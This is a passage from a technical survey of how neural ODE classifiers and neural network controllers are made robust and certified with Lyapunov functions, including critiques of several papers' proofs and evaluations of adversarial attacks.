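| Budget | TRADES alone, AutoAttack | SODEF, AutoAttack images transferred | SODEF, APGD images transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
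| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.9 | 60.9 | 52.2 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 59.1 | 66.8 | 58.2 |

The reported gain disappears in both norms. The 1.7-point difference is only 17 of 1,000 images, so the test is good evidence that SODEF does not make the network more robust, but weak evidence that it makes it less so. An attack designed for SODEF could lower its measured robustness further. SODEF also takes twice as long to run as the TRADES network.

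The same thing happened with a stronger base network. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, a SODEF version of that network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% when a transferred attack was added. The base network alone scores about 66.6%.

Adaptive step sizes do not seem to be the cause. Kang and colleagues tried five solvers, three of them with a fixed step, and accuracy under a one-step gradient attack stayed between 68% and 71%. Their transfer tests conflict. Perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-18 cut SODEF's accuracy from 55.6% to 34%, which they acknowledge could be due to gradient masking. In another test, transferred images lowered accuracy less than a direct attack did, and they concluded that the ODE does not mask gradients. But that test replaced the learned f with a linear one, f(z) = −CCᵀz, so it is weak evidence about the model in the main experiments.

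The ODE's running time, T, affects measured robustness more. On CIFAR-100, Kang and colleagues used a feature extractor without adversarial training and an ℓ2 perturbation budget of 0.5. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 4.9% at T = 5 to 30.7% at T = 7 and 78.8% at T = 8. AutoAttack depends almost entirely on gradients against this model, because Square, its only gradient-free attack, left even the undefended network with 84.5% accuracy. Croce and colleagues tested only the version built on TRADES, so they did not run their transfer attack on the CIFAR-100 model.

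### Stability without a known distance

The earlier example, dx/dt = x − x³, has stable equilibria at 1 and −1. A starting state of 0.01 flows to 1, but it lies 0.01 from the boundary, so a perturbation of −0.02 sends it to −1. By time 5, the two paths have reached 0.83 and −0.83, and the system has enlarged the perturbation by a factor of 83.

SODEF's theory does not establish how far from an equilibrium is safe. Kang and colleagues write that an exact bound on the perturbation is hard to derive because it depends on the data and the weights.

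The same equation also shows how stability can hide a nearby boundary from an attacker. States that start at 0.1 and 0.11 are both almost exactly 1 by time 10. At 0.1, the slope of the final state with respect to the starting state is about 0.000002, so a gradient attack has almost no gradient to follow, although the boundary is only 0.1 away. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists vanishing gradients from repeated evaluation of a network as a standard form of masking, and an ODE solver evaluates f many times. This may be why SODEF's measured accuracy jumps as T grows. A transfer attack avoids this problem because it gets its directions from a network without the ODE. If the perturbation moves the features into another class's region of attraction, the ODE settles stably on the wrong answer.

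### Negative eigenvalues and temporary growth

Negative eigenvalues guarantee that a linear system eventually decays, but it can grow first. Take dy/dt = Ay with

A = [ −1, 10 ; 0, −1 ].

Both eigenvalues are −1. The matrix that maps the starting state to the state at time t is

e^(−t) · [ 1, 10t ; 0, 1 ].

At time 1, the flow map sends the vector (0, 1) to (3.68, 0.37), and its spectral norm is 3.7. By time 5, the norm has fallen to 0.34. A network that stops at time 1 would therefore enlarge some perturbations by a factor of 3.7, even though the system passes every eigenvalue test for stability.

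Huang and colleagues overlook this in their proof for SONet. They correctly show that the block's Jacobian has eigenvalues with negative real parts at every state. The Jacobian is D·(A − γI), where A is the skew-symmetric weight matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of positive slopes. It has the same eigenvalues as M = D^(1/2)·(A − γI)·D^(1/2), and uᵀMu = −γ·uᵀDu for any vector u because the skew-symmetric part cancels. They then conclude that the length of the state (x, z) never increases, but this does not follow from the signs of the eigenvalues' real parts.

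A block with one number in each part is enough to check it. Huang and colleagues use LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, here 0.01. Let W = 1, γ = 0.001 and x = z = 1. The value entering the activation for x is −1.001, so x falls at a rate of about 0.01. The value for z is 0.999, so z rises at a rate of nearly 1. By time 1, the length of the state has grown from 1.41 to 2.22, although the eigenvalues at the starting state have a real part of −0.0005. Even a correct bound on the length would not prove the theorem, which is about the distance between two paths.

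A different Lyapunov function rescues the theorem's conclusion if σ(0) = 0. Let y = (x, z), let v = (A − γI)·y be the values entering the activations, and let V = Σ G(vᵢ), where the derivative of G is σ. Then dv/dt = (A − γI)·σ(v), and the skew-symmetric part cancels in

dV/dt = σ(v)ᵀ·(A − γI)·σ(v) = −γ·‖σ(v)‖².

V falls until v is zero, so every path ends at y = 0. Paths that start close enough together also stay close for any finite time, so the theorem follows. But this kind of stability erases the difference between classes, and with a tiny γ and a running time of 1, the damping has little effect by the end of the run.

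In their experiments, Huang and colleagues set γ to zero, a value the theorem excludes. V then stays constant, so the argument for convergence fails. For example, the system dx/dt = −tanh(z), dz/dt = tanh(x) uses an activation the theorem allows. Its paths circle the origin, and larger circuits take longer. Two paths that start close together on different circuits so drift apart until they are on opposite sides of the origin, and no single ε works for all running times.

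### Conditions that hold only on average

SODEF's row condition is stronger than the eigenvalues require, and it rules out the matrix in the example because 10 is larger than 1. Suppose that, throughout a convex region that paths never leave, every diagonal entry were negative and its absolute value exceeded the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row by a fixed amount. Any two paths in that region would then approach each other in the ℓ∞ norm. The same argument gave ℓ∞ bounds for equilibrium networks. A separate region of this kind for each class would be a basis for a certificate.

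SODEF's training does not establish this. The penalties add up all rows before the exponential, so one strongly negative row can offset one that violates the condition. For example, a Jacobian with 1 and −10 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere gives the sums −9 and −11. Both penalties are then almost zero, yet the system pushes states apart along the first coordinate. The formal conditions treat each row separately but average each row's value over all features, so they allow violations on some images. Both the penalties and the formal conditions use the Jacobian only at z₀, not at the states around it or along the path. Kang and colleagues plot eigenvalues for a trained SODEF, and all of them have negative real parts, but the plot covers only some points and not the states between them.

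The theory's assumptions about the feature extractor are also too weak. They require it to be continuous and never map two images to the same features, but they don't limit how far a small change in the image can move the features. Kang and colleagues perturbed the features directly in one experiment, using a one-step gradient attack of size 0.5. SODEF kept 59.9% accuracy, a plain neural ODE 18.5%, and a network without an ODE almost nothing. The ODE layer may therefore help against feature changes of a given size, but an attacker who can change only the image still benefits from any amplification by the extractor.

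A certified radius would require a proven distance ρ from the features to the edge of a region where the predicted class stays the same, and a Lipschitz constant L for the feature extractor (the layers before the ODE). Neither SONet nor SODEF provides either number. The radius would be ρ/L, so ρ = 0.5 and L = 100 would give 0.005. Later neural ODEs that verify a Lyapunov condition over whole regions address ρ.

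## Neural ODEs with a verified Lyapunov condition

FI-ODE (2022) fixes a region for each class in advance and proves that no path leaves it, even when the image changes by up to ε. It therefore does not need to measure the distance ρ that SODEF leaves unknown. FI-ODE builds on LyaNet, which trains a neural ODE toward a Lyapunov condition but does not verify the condition.

### The classification loss as a Lyapunov function

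Jimenez Rodriguez, Ames and Yue (2022), in *LyaNet*, let the image x drive the equation dη/dt = f(η, x) from time 0 to time 1, while the hidden state η starts at zero for every image. Their Lyapunov function V(η) is the cross-entropy loss the network would have if it stopped at state η. Training aims for

dV/dt ≤ −κ·V

at every state, where κ is a chosen positive number. Integrating this gives V(t) ≤ e^(−κt)·V(0), so the loss itself decays exponentially during the run. If ten classes start out equally likely, the loss starts at ln 10 = 2.30, and with κ = 2 it ends at 0.31 or less. Any loss below ln 2 = 0.69 means that the correct class has a probability above one half, so the prediction is right.

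The robustness bound follows from the same inequality. Let L be the most by which dV/dt can change per unit of change in the image. After a perturbation of size ε, the condition weakens to dV/dt ≤ −κ·V + L·ε. Solving this shows that the prediction stays correct if

δ + (L·ε/κ)·(1 − e^(−κ)) ≤ ln 2,

where δ is the bound on the final loss for the clean image. With κ = 2 and δ = 0.31, the certified radius is 0.88/L.

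LyaNet does not constrain L. A ResNet-18 processes the image before it enters the equation, and if L were 1,000, the radius would be 0.0009. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues report neither L nor any certified radius, so their evidence comes from attacks. On CIFAR-10, under ten steps of projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, LyaNet had 41.0% accuracy and an ordinarily trained neural ODE had 24.3%. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the two differed by less than one percentage point.

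### Why a small training loss does not establish the condition

LyaNet's training loss is the average of max(0, dV/dt + κ·V) over training images and states. The theorem requires this average to be exactly zero, and even a small positive average can include a violation that stops the system.

Suppose a state η should travel from 0 to 1, with V = 1 − η and κ = 1. It moves forward at speed 1 everywhere except between 0.50 and 0.51, where it moves backward at speed 1. A path that starts at 0 gets stuck at 0.50. The violation of the Lyapunov condition in that interval is about 1.5, but the interval makes up only 1% of the states, so the average loss is about 0.015. If training draws 100 random states, there is a 37% chance that none falls in the interval, and the measured loss is then zero.

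In higher dimensions, random samples leave much larger gaps. Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues used 500 samples for a state with 100 coordinates, although a cube in that space has 2¹⁰⁰ corners. A second version of LyaNet samples states only along the paths of training images, but the robustness bound needs the condition to hold at the states a perturbed image visits, which may lie off those paths. Neither version checks the condition on test images.

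### A region that paths cannot leave

FI-ODE adds the missing check. Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *FI-ODE*, use a state η that is itself a list of class probabilities, so its entries are nonnegative and add up to 1. (The first author, Yujia Huang, is not the Huang of the SONet paper.) For an image with label y, the correct region contains all states in which entry y is the largest. The Lyapunov function is

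V(η) = 1 − (η_y − the largest other entry).

V is 0 when class y has probability 1, and it is 1 exactly on the decision boundary, where class y and the most probable other class have equal probability.

A set is forward invariant if no path inside it can leave. To prove this, it is enough to show that V does not increase anywhere on the boundary, because a path would have to cross the boundary to leave. This condition applies only on the boundary, unlike LyaNet's, which applies to all states and prescribes a rate of decrease. Here V must strictly decrease on the boundary, because every image starts at a boundary point where all classes are equally likely. From there the state moves into the correct region and stays in it, so the prediction is correct at any later time.

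The next step extends the condition to perturbed images. The image first passes through a network g made of four convolutional and three fully connected layers, all orthogonal. A perturbation of size ε therefore moves g(x) by at most ε. The layers that combine g(x) with the state are orthogonal too, so the velocity f also changes by at most ε, whatever the state. Since V has a Lipschitz constant of √2, its rate of change shifts by at most √2·ε. The region is thus forward invariant for every perturbed image if

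dV/dt ≤ −√2·ε

on the whole boundary for the clean image. The certified radius is the slowest decrease found anywhere on the boundary, divided by √2. This is the usual formula m/(√2·L) with L = 1 and the rate of decrease in place of the margin.

For example, with three classes and the first class correct, the state (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) is on the boundary. If the velocity there is (0.3, −0.1, −0.2), the first class gains on the second at a rate of 0.4. The condition holds at this point for perturbations up to 0.28, but another boundary point could make the image's certified radius smaller.

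Another component keeps the state a valid list of probabilities by replacing the network's velocity with the nearest one whose entries add up to zero and that pushes no probability below zero. Without this step, the boundary would extend to infinity, and no finite set of samples could cover it.

### From sampled points to the whole boundary

A program can evaluate dV/dt at only finitely many points, so a Lipschitz bound is needed to cover the points in between. Suppose V falls at a rate of at least 0.1 at every sample, and dV/dt has a Lipschitz constant of 2 with respect to the state. Within 0.05 of a sample, dV/dt can be higher by at most 2 · 0.05 = 0.1, so it is still at most zero. If every boundary point lies within 0.05 of some sample, the region is forward invariant. If perturbing the image can raise dV/dt by a further 0.06, only 0.04 is left for the gaps between samples, so every boundary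 point must lie within 0.02 of a sample.

The number of samples needed grows rapidly with the dimension. On a boundary of length 1, ten samples are enough to put every point within 0.05 of a sample. The boundary for ten classes has eight dimensions, and covering an eight-dimensional cube of side 1 to the same distance with a regular grid takes about 5 × 10¹¹ points.

FI-ODE uses a coarser grid. Its samples are all boundary states whose entries are multiples of 1/N. Huang and colleagues prove that every boundary point differs from some sample by at most 1/N in each entry. With N = 40 and ten classes, the distance to the nearest sample is at most √10/40 = 0.079. If f has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the state as well, dV/dt can rise by up to 0.11 between samples. A perturbation of 36/255 can add up to 0.20, so V has to fall at a rate of at least 0.31 at every sample. With N = 20,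 the rate has to be at least 0.42.

The Lipschitz constant of 1 is questionable. It holds for the orthogonal layers, but the component that keeps entries from going negative limits each velocity by an amount that changes about twice as fast as the state. The true constant can therefore exceed 1. FI-ODE's second method does not have this problem. It uses CROWN, a program that computes bounds on a network's outputs from a range for each input, and extends these bounds through the correcting component by interval arithmetic.

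Both methods certify the differential equation. A solver that takes large steps could still jump across the boundary, even though the velocity there points inward. A full guarantee for the program would therefore also need a bound on the solver's error.

### Certified accuracy and cost

Huang and colleagues developed FI-ODE mainly for controllers of physical systems, but also tested it on classification. On MNIST, it certified 95.75% of the test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 and 81.65% at 0.2. An earlier Lipschitz certificate for monotone equilibrium networks reached 83.09% and 50.56% at the same radii. The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results in percent at radius 0.141 (36/255).

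| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE without Lyapunov training | 69.05 | 56.94 | 16.81 |
| LyaNet with adaptive sampling | 82.83 | 74.81 | 0 |
| LyaNet with orthogonal layers | 73.15 | 64.87 | 41.43 |
| FI-ODE (both additions) | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |

Adaptive sampling gradually shifts the training samples from all states to the correct region. It raises clean accuracy by 5 points but certified accuracy by less than one point. The orthogonal layers matter far more, since without them LyaNet has no certified accuracy, even though it has the highest accuracy under attack.

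These certificates require a lot of computation. With N = 20, the Lipschitz method needed 367,000 samples and certified no images. With N = 40, it needed 41 million samples and 2.8 seconds, and certified 33.46%. CROWN raised this to 42.27% but took 240 seconds. These times are presumably per image, because one graphics processor could not evaluate 41 million states for each of 10,000 images in 2.8 seconds. If so, certifying the whole test set with CROWN would take 28 days. For 100 classes, the boundary has 98 dimensions, and even two samples per dimension would require 3 × 10²⁹ samples in total.

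The 1-Lipschitz networks described earlier certify much higher accuracy at the same radius. A network of convex-potential layers has almost the same clean accuracy as FI-ODE, 78.5%, and certifies 64.4%. LipNeXt certifies 73.2% without generated training images and 81.7% with them. Their certificates also take far less computation. Part of the gap may come from size, as the convex-potential network has 236 million weights. Part comes from the loose proof. FI-ODE's true robust accuracy lies between the certified 42.27% and the 67.45% it keeps under AutoAttack. The condition also requires a steady decrease on the entire boundary, including states that no perturbed version of the image would reach.

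### Learning the region through Zubov's equation

FI-ODE chooses its region by hand. A theorem by the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov makes it possible to learn the exact region of attraction instead. Suppose that a function W is zero at an equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and approaches 1 at the edge of some region. If it also satisfies

dW/dt = −Φ·(1 − W)

inside the region, where Φ is positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, then the region of attraction is exactly the set where W < 1.

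For the equation dx/dt = x − x³ and its equilibrium at 1, one such function is W = 1 − e^(−(ln x)²), with Φ = 2(x² − 1)·ln x. W approaches 1 as x tends to zero or infinity, so the region of attraction is all positive numbers. The earlier function (x − 1)² proved convergence only for x between 0 and 2.

Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, apply this theorem to classifiers. Their Zubov-Net has one equilibrium and one learned function W for each class, and predicts the class whose W is smallest at the final state. A consistency loss penalizes violations of Zubov's equation, and a separation loss pushes the regions of different classes apart. If the consistency loss is exactly zero, a correctly classified image has the certified radius

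(1 − W) / (L_φ·L_W),

where W is the correct class's function at the starting state, L_φ is the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor and L_W that of W.

No trained Zubov-Net can meet this condition. The functions have the form W = 1 − e^(−V), where V is a network's finite output, so W is below 1 everywhere. With zero loss, every class's region of attraction would therefore be the whole space, which is impossible because no state can converge to two equilibria. In practice, training leaves a consistency loss of about 0.03. Luo and colleagues report no certified radii or Lipschitz constants, so Zubov-Net's robustness has been measured but not proved.

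Accuracy varies widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, Zubov-Net kept 57.81% accuracy under ten steps of APGD, 24.91% under the gradient-free Square attack and 6.84% under AutoAttack. The large gap between APGD and Square again suggests gradient masking, or a gradient attack that is too weak. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 50.23% under the same APGD attack, which is some evidence that the attack was too weak. LyaNet fell from 52.37% under APGD to 4.32% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training alone reached up to 25.13% under AutoAttack, and adding Zubov-Net to it gave 25.81%.

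Zubov-Net's robustness does not seem to come from the adaptive solver, DOPRI5. Its average accuracy over ten kinds of noise and attack stayed within two points when fixed-step RK4 or Euler solvers replaced DOPRI5, whereas SONet's apparent robustness vanished with the same change.

Harting and colleagues build a version of Zubov's equation into the network instead of penalizing violations. A projection layer adjusts the velocity along the gradient of a learned function V so that

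dV/dt = −ω·(1 − V²)

holds at every state in the region, where ω is positive away from the equilibrium. The equilibrium is then exponentially stable, and its region of attraction is exactly the set V < 1. Earlier projection layers forced V to fall at a fixed relative rate everywhere. That rules out a bounded region of attraction, because paths that start on its edge run along the edge, where a suitable V stays constant. The factor 1 − V² removes the conflict, as it vanishes there.

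This guarantee requires neither sampling nor a training loss of zero, but the layer is used for a different task, learning the equations of a physical system from recorded trajectories. The proof covers the learned model, not the physical system itself. The model has one equilibrium and no classes, so an attack cannot cause a misclassification.

### Contractivity penalties for convolutional ODEs

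Another approach penalizes the separation of neighboring paths. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2025), in *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, study the equation dx/dt = σ(W·x + b), where the slope of σ lies between two positive numbers a and b̄. They prove that the system contracts if every diagonal entry of W is negative and satisfies

2a·|Wᵢᵢ| > ρ + b̄·Σ (|Wᵢⱼ| + |Wⱼᵢ|),

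where the sum runs over all j other than i. For convolutions, a program can check a version of this condition on the kernels alone, without writing out W.

The condition is strict. In the experiments, a = 0.1, b̄ = 1 and ρ = 2, so if the sum is 3, the diagonal entry must be below −25. Training only penalizes violations, and Zakwan and colleagues do not report whether the final weights satisfy the condition.

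Even if they did, the guarantee would be weak. The condition makes the squared distance between two paths shrink at rate ρ, so the distance itself shrinks at rate ρ/2, half the rate that the paper states. Over the ODE's running time of 0.1, this guarantees a reduction of only about 10%. Nothing limits how much the convolution before the ODE and the last layer amplify a perturbation, so the paper certifies no radius for any image.

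The measured gains are larger than that 10% would suggest. With ten fixed Euler steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the penalty raised accuracy under projected gradient descent from 36% to 66% on MNIST and from 11% to 26% on FashionMNIST, a similar benchmark of clothing images. Clean accuracy did not change. In a transfer test, perturbations made on the unpenalized MNIST network left the penalized one with 89.3% accuracy. A direct attack left it with 64.9%, so the test showed no sign of gradient masking. Zakwan and colleagues did not test stronger attacks such as AutoAttack.

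### Suppressing finite-time Lyapunov exponents

Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, penalize the actual stretching of small perturbations. Let J be the Jacobian of the map from the starting state to the state at time T. The largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

λ = (1/T)·ln ‖J‖₂,

so the system stretches a tiny perturbation by at most e^(λT). This number detects the temporary growth that eigenvalues miss. For the earlier matrix with two eigenvalues of −1 and an off-diagonal entry of 10, λ is 1.3 at time 1 and −0.2 at time 5.

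The penalty averages λ over the training points, with no reward for pushing it below a small threshold. The penalty does not yield a certificate, because J describes only infinitesimal changes at each training point, and λ could be much larger a short distance away.

Kuehn and Wöhrer classify points in the plane whose two classes form interlocking half-moons, solving the equation with Euler steps of 0.1 up to time 10. In their trained networks, the exponent is largest along a narrow ridge closely following the decision boundary. Suppressing the exponent over the whole run lowered it almost everywhere but hardly changed the predictions, because the last layer compensated. The suppression therefore added little robustness, just as reducing L by rescaling the scores adds little.

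Suppressing the exponent only up to time 2, when most of the class separation happens, widened the band of uncertain predictions around the boundary. This makes confident mistakes rarer and may help a system detect attacks. It does not by itself increase how far an attacker must move an input to change its predicted class, because the boundary can stay in place while the band widens.

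## Verifying neural network controllers with Lyapunov functions

A neural network can also control a machine. At each step, the network takes the machine's state as input and outputs an action, such as a motor's torque. The controller is robust if the machine returns to its target after something pushes it away. The Lyapunov conditions resemble those that FI-ODE imposes inside a classifier, but they must hold throughout a region of physical states.

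### The conditions in discrete time

Let the machine follow x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), where x is the state, π the controller and f the physics. For a pendulum, x holds the angle and the angular velocity, and the target x* could be the upright position. The proof needs a Lyapunov function V, zero at x* and positive elsewhere, and a set {V ≤ c} on which

V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x(t))

for a fixed κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps.

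A verifier can check only a bounded region, usually a box, and a decrease in the Lyapunov function V throughout the box does not guarantee that the system stays inside it. Suppose the box contains all states with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the system moves from (x₁, x₂) to (3x₂, 0). Let V = x₁² + 10x₂². The next value of V is 9x₂², which is at most 0.9·V, so V falls by at least 10% from every state in the box. But the state (0, 1) moves to (3, 0), which is outside the box, where the verifier has not checked the conditions and the system may diverge.

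This cannot happen if the whole set {V ≤ c} lies inside the box, because the next state is then also in the set. In the example, c can be at most 1, which limits x₂ to about 0.32.

### A learner and a falsifier

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020; first presented in 2019) trains the controller and V together. The system runs in continuous time, so V must satisfy dV/dt < 0. A learner runs gradient descent on the average of max(0, −V) + max(0, dV/dt) over sampled states, plus the square of V at the target. A falsifier then searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions. Any state it finds goes into the training samples, and the learner continues. The loop ends when the falsifier proves that no such state exists.

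Their falsifier is dReal, a solver for logical formulas about real numbers. It either proves that a formula has no solution or returns a solution to a slightly loosened version of the formula. Its proofs are therefore reliable, but a state it returns may be a false alarm. False alarms only add harmless training samples. The search excludes a small ball around the target, where V and dV/dt both approach zero and numerical errors would dominate.

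For an inverted pendulum, which has two state coordinates, the loop took 26 seconds and produced a V that is valid up to a distance of 6 from the target. For a two-link pendulum, which has four coordinates, the loop took nearly two hours and produced a V that is valid only up to a distance of 0.5. Chang and colleagues slightly loosened the conditions for the two-link pendulum and for a six-coordinate model of a landing aircraft to avoid numerical trouble in dReal, so these two results are not full proofs.

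A more basic fault is that the method does not force the controller to hold the machine still at the target, as *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) points out. The target may therefore not be an equilibrium, in which case the claim of convergence fails. The falsifier can miss this because it skips the states next to the target.

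Li and colleagues exclude a small set {V ≤ c₁} instead of a ball. They check that V decreases wherever it lies between c₁ and a larger value c₂, and that no path leaves through the side of the box. Every path that starts in {V ≤ c₂} then reaches {V ≤ c₁} and stays there, so the guarantee also covers paths that start in the excluded set.

### Exact verification with mixed-integer programs

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, built the equilibrium into the formulas. Their controller is

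π(x) = φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*,

clipped to the limits of the motors, where φ is a network and u* is the action that holds the machine at the target. Their Lyapunov function is

V(x) = g(x) − g(x*) + ‖R·(x − x*)‖₁,

where g is a second network and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The difference g(x) − g(x*) is zero at the target but usually slopes there, so it is negative on one side. The last term outweighs the slope if R is large enough.

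The method works in discrete time and uses a third network to model the physics. All three networks use leaky ReLUs, as SONet does. The violation V(x(t+1)) − (1 − κ)·V(x(t)) is therefore piecewise linear in the state, and a mixed-integer program can find its exact maximum over the box. The program has one binary variable per neuron, which indicates whether the neuron's input is positive. Once these variables are fixed, the problem is linear. A maximum of zero proves the decrease. If the maximum is positive, the program returns the state with the largest violation.

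Dai and colleagues compared two ways to use these states, on fairly small regions. The first method, which adds them to the training set, took 8 seconds on average for a pendulum but did not finish within five days for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors whose state has 12 coordinates. The second, which uses gradient descent to reduce the worst violation, took 224 seconds for the pendulum and 66 hours for the quadrotor. They suspect the first method overfits because a limited number of states cannot represent a 12-dimensional region.

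In the worst case, the time to solve a mixed-integer program grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so all the networks have to be small, including the one that approximates the system's dynamics. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Clark and colleagues, 2023) keeps the mixed-integer verifier but adds faster, approximate gradient-based checks during training.

### Cheap attacks first, verification afterwards

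In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) run the computationally demanding verifier only after training. During training, they use projected gradient descent on a GPU to search in large batches for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. The search may miss some of these states, but the guarantee does not depend on the search.

Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, extends the CROWN program that FI-ODE uses. It treats the controller, the physics and V as one formula. For a given box, it encloses each nonlinear step between two linear functions, then combines these into a linear bound on the whole formula. The worst value of that bound over the box is easy to compute. If the bound is too loose, the program splits the box and computes new bounds on the smaller boxes.

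For example, suppose we want to prove that relu(x) > 0.5x − 0.1 for x between −1 and 1. The lower bound relu(x) ≥ 0 is too weak to prove this, because the right-hand side is 0.4 at x = 1. If we split the interval at zero, relu(x) equals 0 on the left half and x on the right, and the inequality holds on both halves. The method also handles sines and cosines, so we don't need to approximate the physics with a network.

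Yang and colleagues also changed what the verifier has to prove. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout the box and then looked for the largest set {V ≤ c} inside it. Their certified region is the part of {V < ρ} that lies in the box. For every state in the box, the verifier must show either that V ≥ ρ, or that V decreases by the required factor and the next state is still in the box.

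States outside the certified region need not satisfy any condition, and the region can now extend along the edge of the box. For the system x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) on the square from −1 to 1, with V = ‖x‖₂², the certified region grows from the unit disk to the full square, a gain of 27% in area. For a planar quadrotor, which moves only in a vertical plane and has six coordinates, the old requirement made certification impossible because attacks kept finding states that violated it.

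Yang and colleagues also found an error in Wu and colleagues' code for a planar aircraft with six coordinates. The program was supposed to skip only states with all coordinates close to zero, but it skipped every state with any coordinate close to zero. With a threshold of 0.1 in a box from −1 to 1, this leaves 47% of the box unchecked. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, training on this system no longer succeeded.

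### Training on the verifier's bounds

A controller can withstand every attack and still be slow to verify if the verifier's linear bounds are loose for it. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore train on these bounds. They divide the box into smaller ones, compute an upper bound on the violation in each, and adjust the weights to push these upper bounds below zero. Whenever a small box fails, they split it in two. The loss also rewards a large certified region, since otherwise training could satisfy the condition by making V ≥ ρ almost everywhere.

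For the planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million during 1.5 hours of training. By the end, 95.6% of them passed without further splitting, and α,β-CROWN completed the proof by splitting the rest. For a quadrotor with a lidar sensor, which measures distances with light, verification took 0.8 hours when the verifier started from the boxes produced in training, and had not finished after 12 hours when it didn't.

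The table gives the volume of each certified region and the time α,β-CROWN took to verify it. Volumes are comparable only within a row. The pendulum and path-tracking rows use the looser of two limits on the controller's action.

| System | Coordinates | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 53.3 (11 s) | 239 (33 s) | 505 (1.8 s) |
| Path tracking | 2 | 14.4 (12 s) | 18.3 (39 s) | 20.8 (3.0 s) |
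| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.037 (2.2 min) | – | 1.35 (2.7 s) |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | – | – | 47.0 (16 s) |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | – | 3.29 (1.1 h) | 54.4 (49 s) |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | – | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ (8.9 h) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ (0.8 h) |

Shi and colleagues' regions fill 88% of the box for the pendulum, 8% for the pole on a cart, and 1% for the planar quadrotor. In high dimensions, even a large gain in volume can mean only a small gain in width. Shi and colleagues' region for the planar quadrotor has 16 times the volume of Yang and colleagues' region, but is only about 1.6 times as wide in each direction.

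### Sampling near the edge of the region

Li and colleagues enlarge the region by choosing better training samples. Their final region for the pole on a cart fills less than 1% of the training box, so nearly all random samples would fall outside it. They use Zubov's equation to locate the edge. With the target at zero, one solution is

W(x) = tanh(a · ∫ ‖x(t)‖^p dt),

where the integral runs along the whole path that starts at x, and a and p are positive constants. W is below 1 where this integral is finite and is set to 1 where it is not. Training draws one batch of states from inside the current estimate of the region and another from where the learned function is close to 1. It also enlarges the box to include the states that converging paths visit.

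Li and colleagues avoid simulating every path to the end by computing the integral over a short time, sometimes only 0.01 seconds, and estimating the rest with the network's own value at the state reached. A second stage of training then removes violations at states found by attacks.

The certified region for the pole on a cart had a volume of 306, compared with 0.93 for Shi and colleagues' method, so it was about four times as wide in each direction. Verification took 21 hours because, in continuous time, dV/dt multiplies the gradient of V by the velocity, and linear bounds on products are loose. On systems with two coordinates, α,β-CROWN took less than 4 seconds, while dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours.

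The largest reported gain, for the planar quadrotor, is not certified. The region has about 150,000 times the volume of Shi and colleagues' region, or seven times the width in each direction. Attacks found no violations in it, but the verifier proved only that paths cannot leave the set {V ≤ 0.2}. That proof took 58 hours and does not show that the paths converge. For a 12-coordinate quadrotor, more than a million simulated paths all converged, but longer attacks still found states with violations.

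Simulated convergence is weaker evidence of stability than a decreasing Lyapunov function V. After only the first stage of training, every simulated trajectory of the cart-pole system converged, but the Lyapunov condition failed under attack in every run.

### How large a disturbance the certificate allows

A disturbance, such as a gust of wind, moves the next state away from the model's prediction. Suppose the certified set is {V ≤ 1}, κ = 0.1, and V has Lipschitz constant 2. From any state in the set, the undisturbed next state has V ≤ 0.9. A disturbance that moves this state by at most 0.05 raises V by at most 2 · 0.05 = 0.1, so V is still at most 1. The system therefore stays in the set, even if a disturbance of this size occurs at every step.

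A decrease of 0.1 on the boundary alone would not be enough, because in discrete time a path can jump over the boundary without landing on it. From a state inside the set, V might fall only from 0.95 to 0.94, and the same disturbance could then raise it to 1.04. The factor 1 − κ prevents this because it limits the next value of V to 0.9 from everywhere in the set.

Smaller disturbances let the system come closer to the target. If each disturbance moves the state by at most 0.01, then V(x(t+1)) ≤ 0.9·V(x(t)) + 0.02. Applying this inequality repeatedly brings the bound on V down toward 0.2, where the 10% decrease equals the 0.02 added by the disturbance. Convergence to the target itself is no longer guaranteed.

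Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial, treat the disturbance w as an extra input to the verifier. It checks that

V(f(x, π(x), w)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + s(w)

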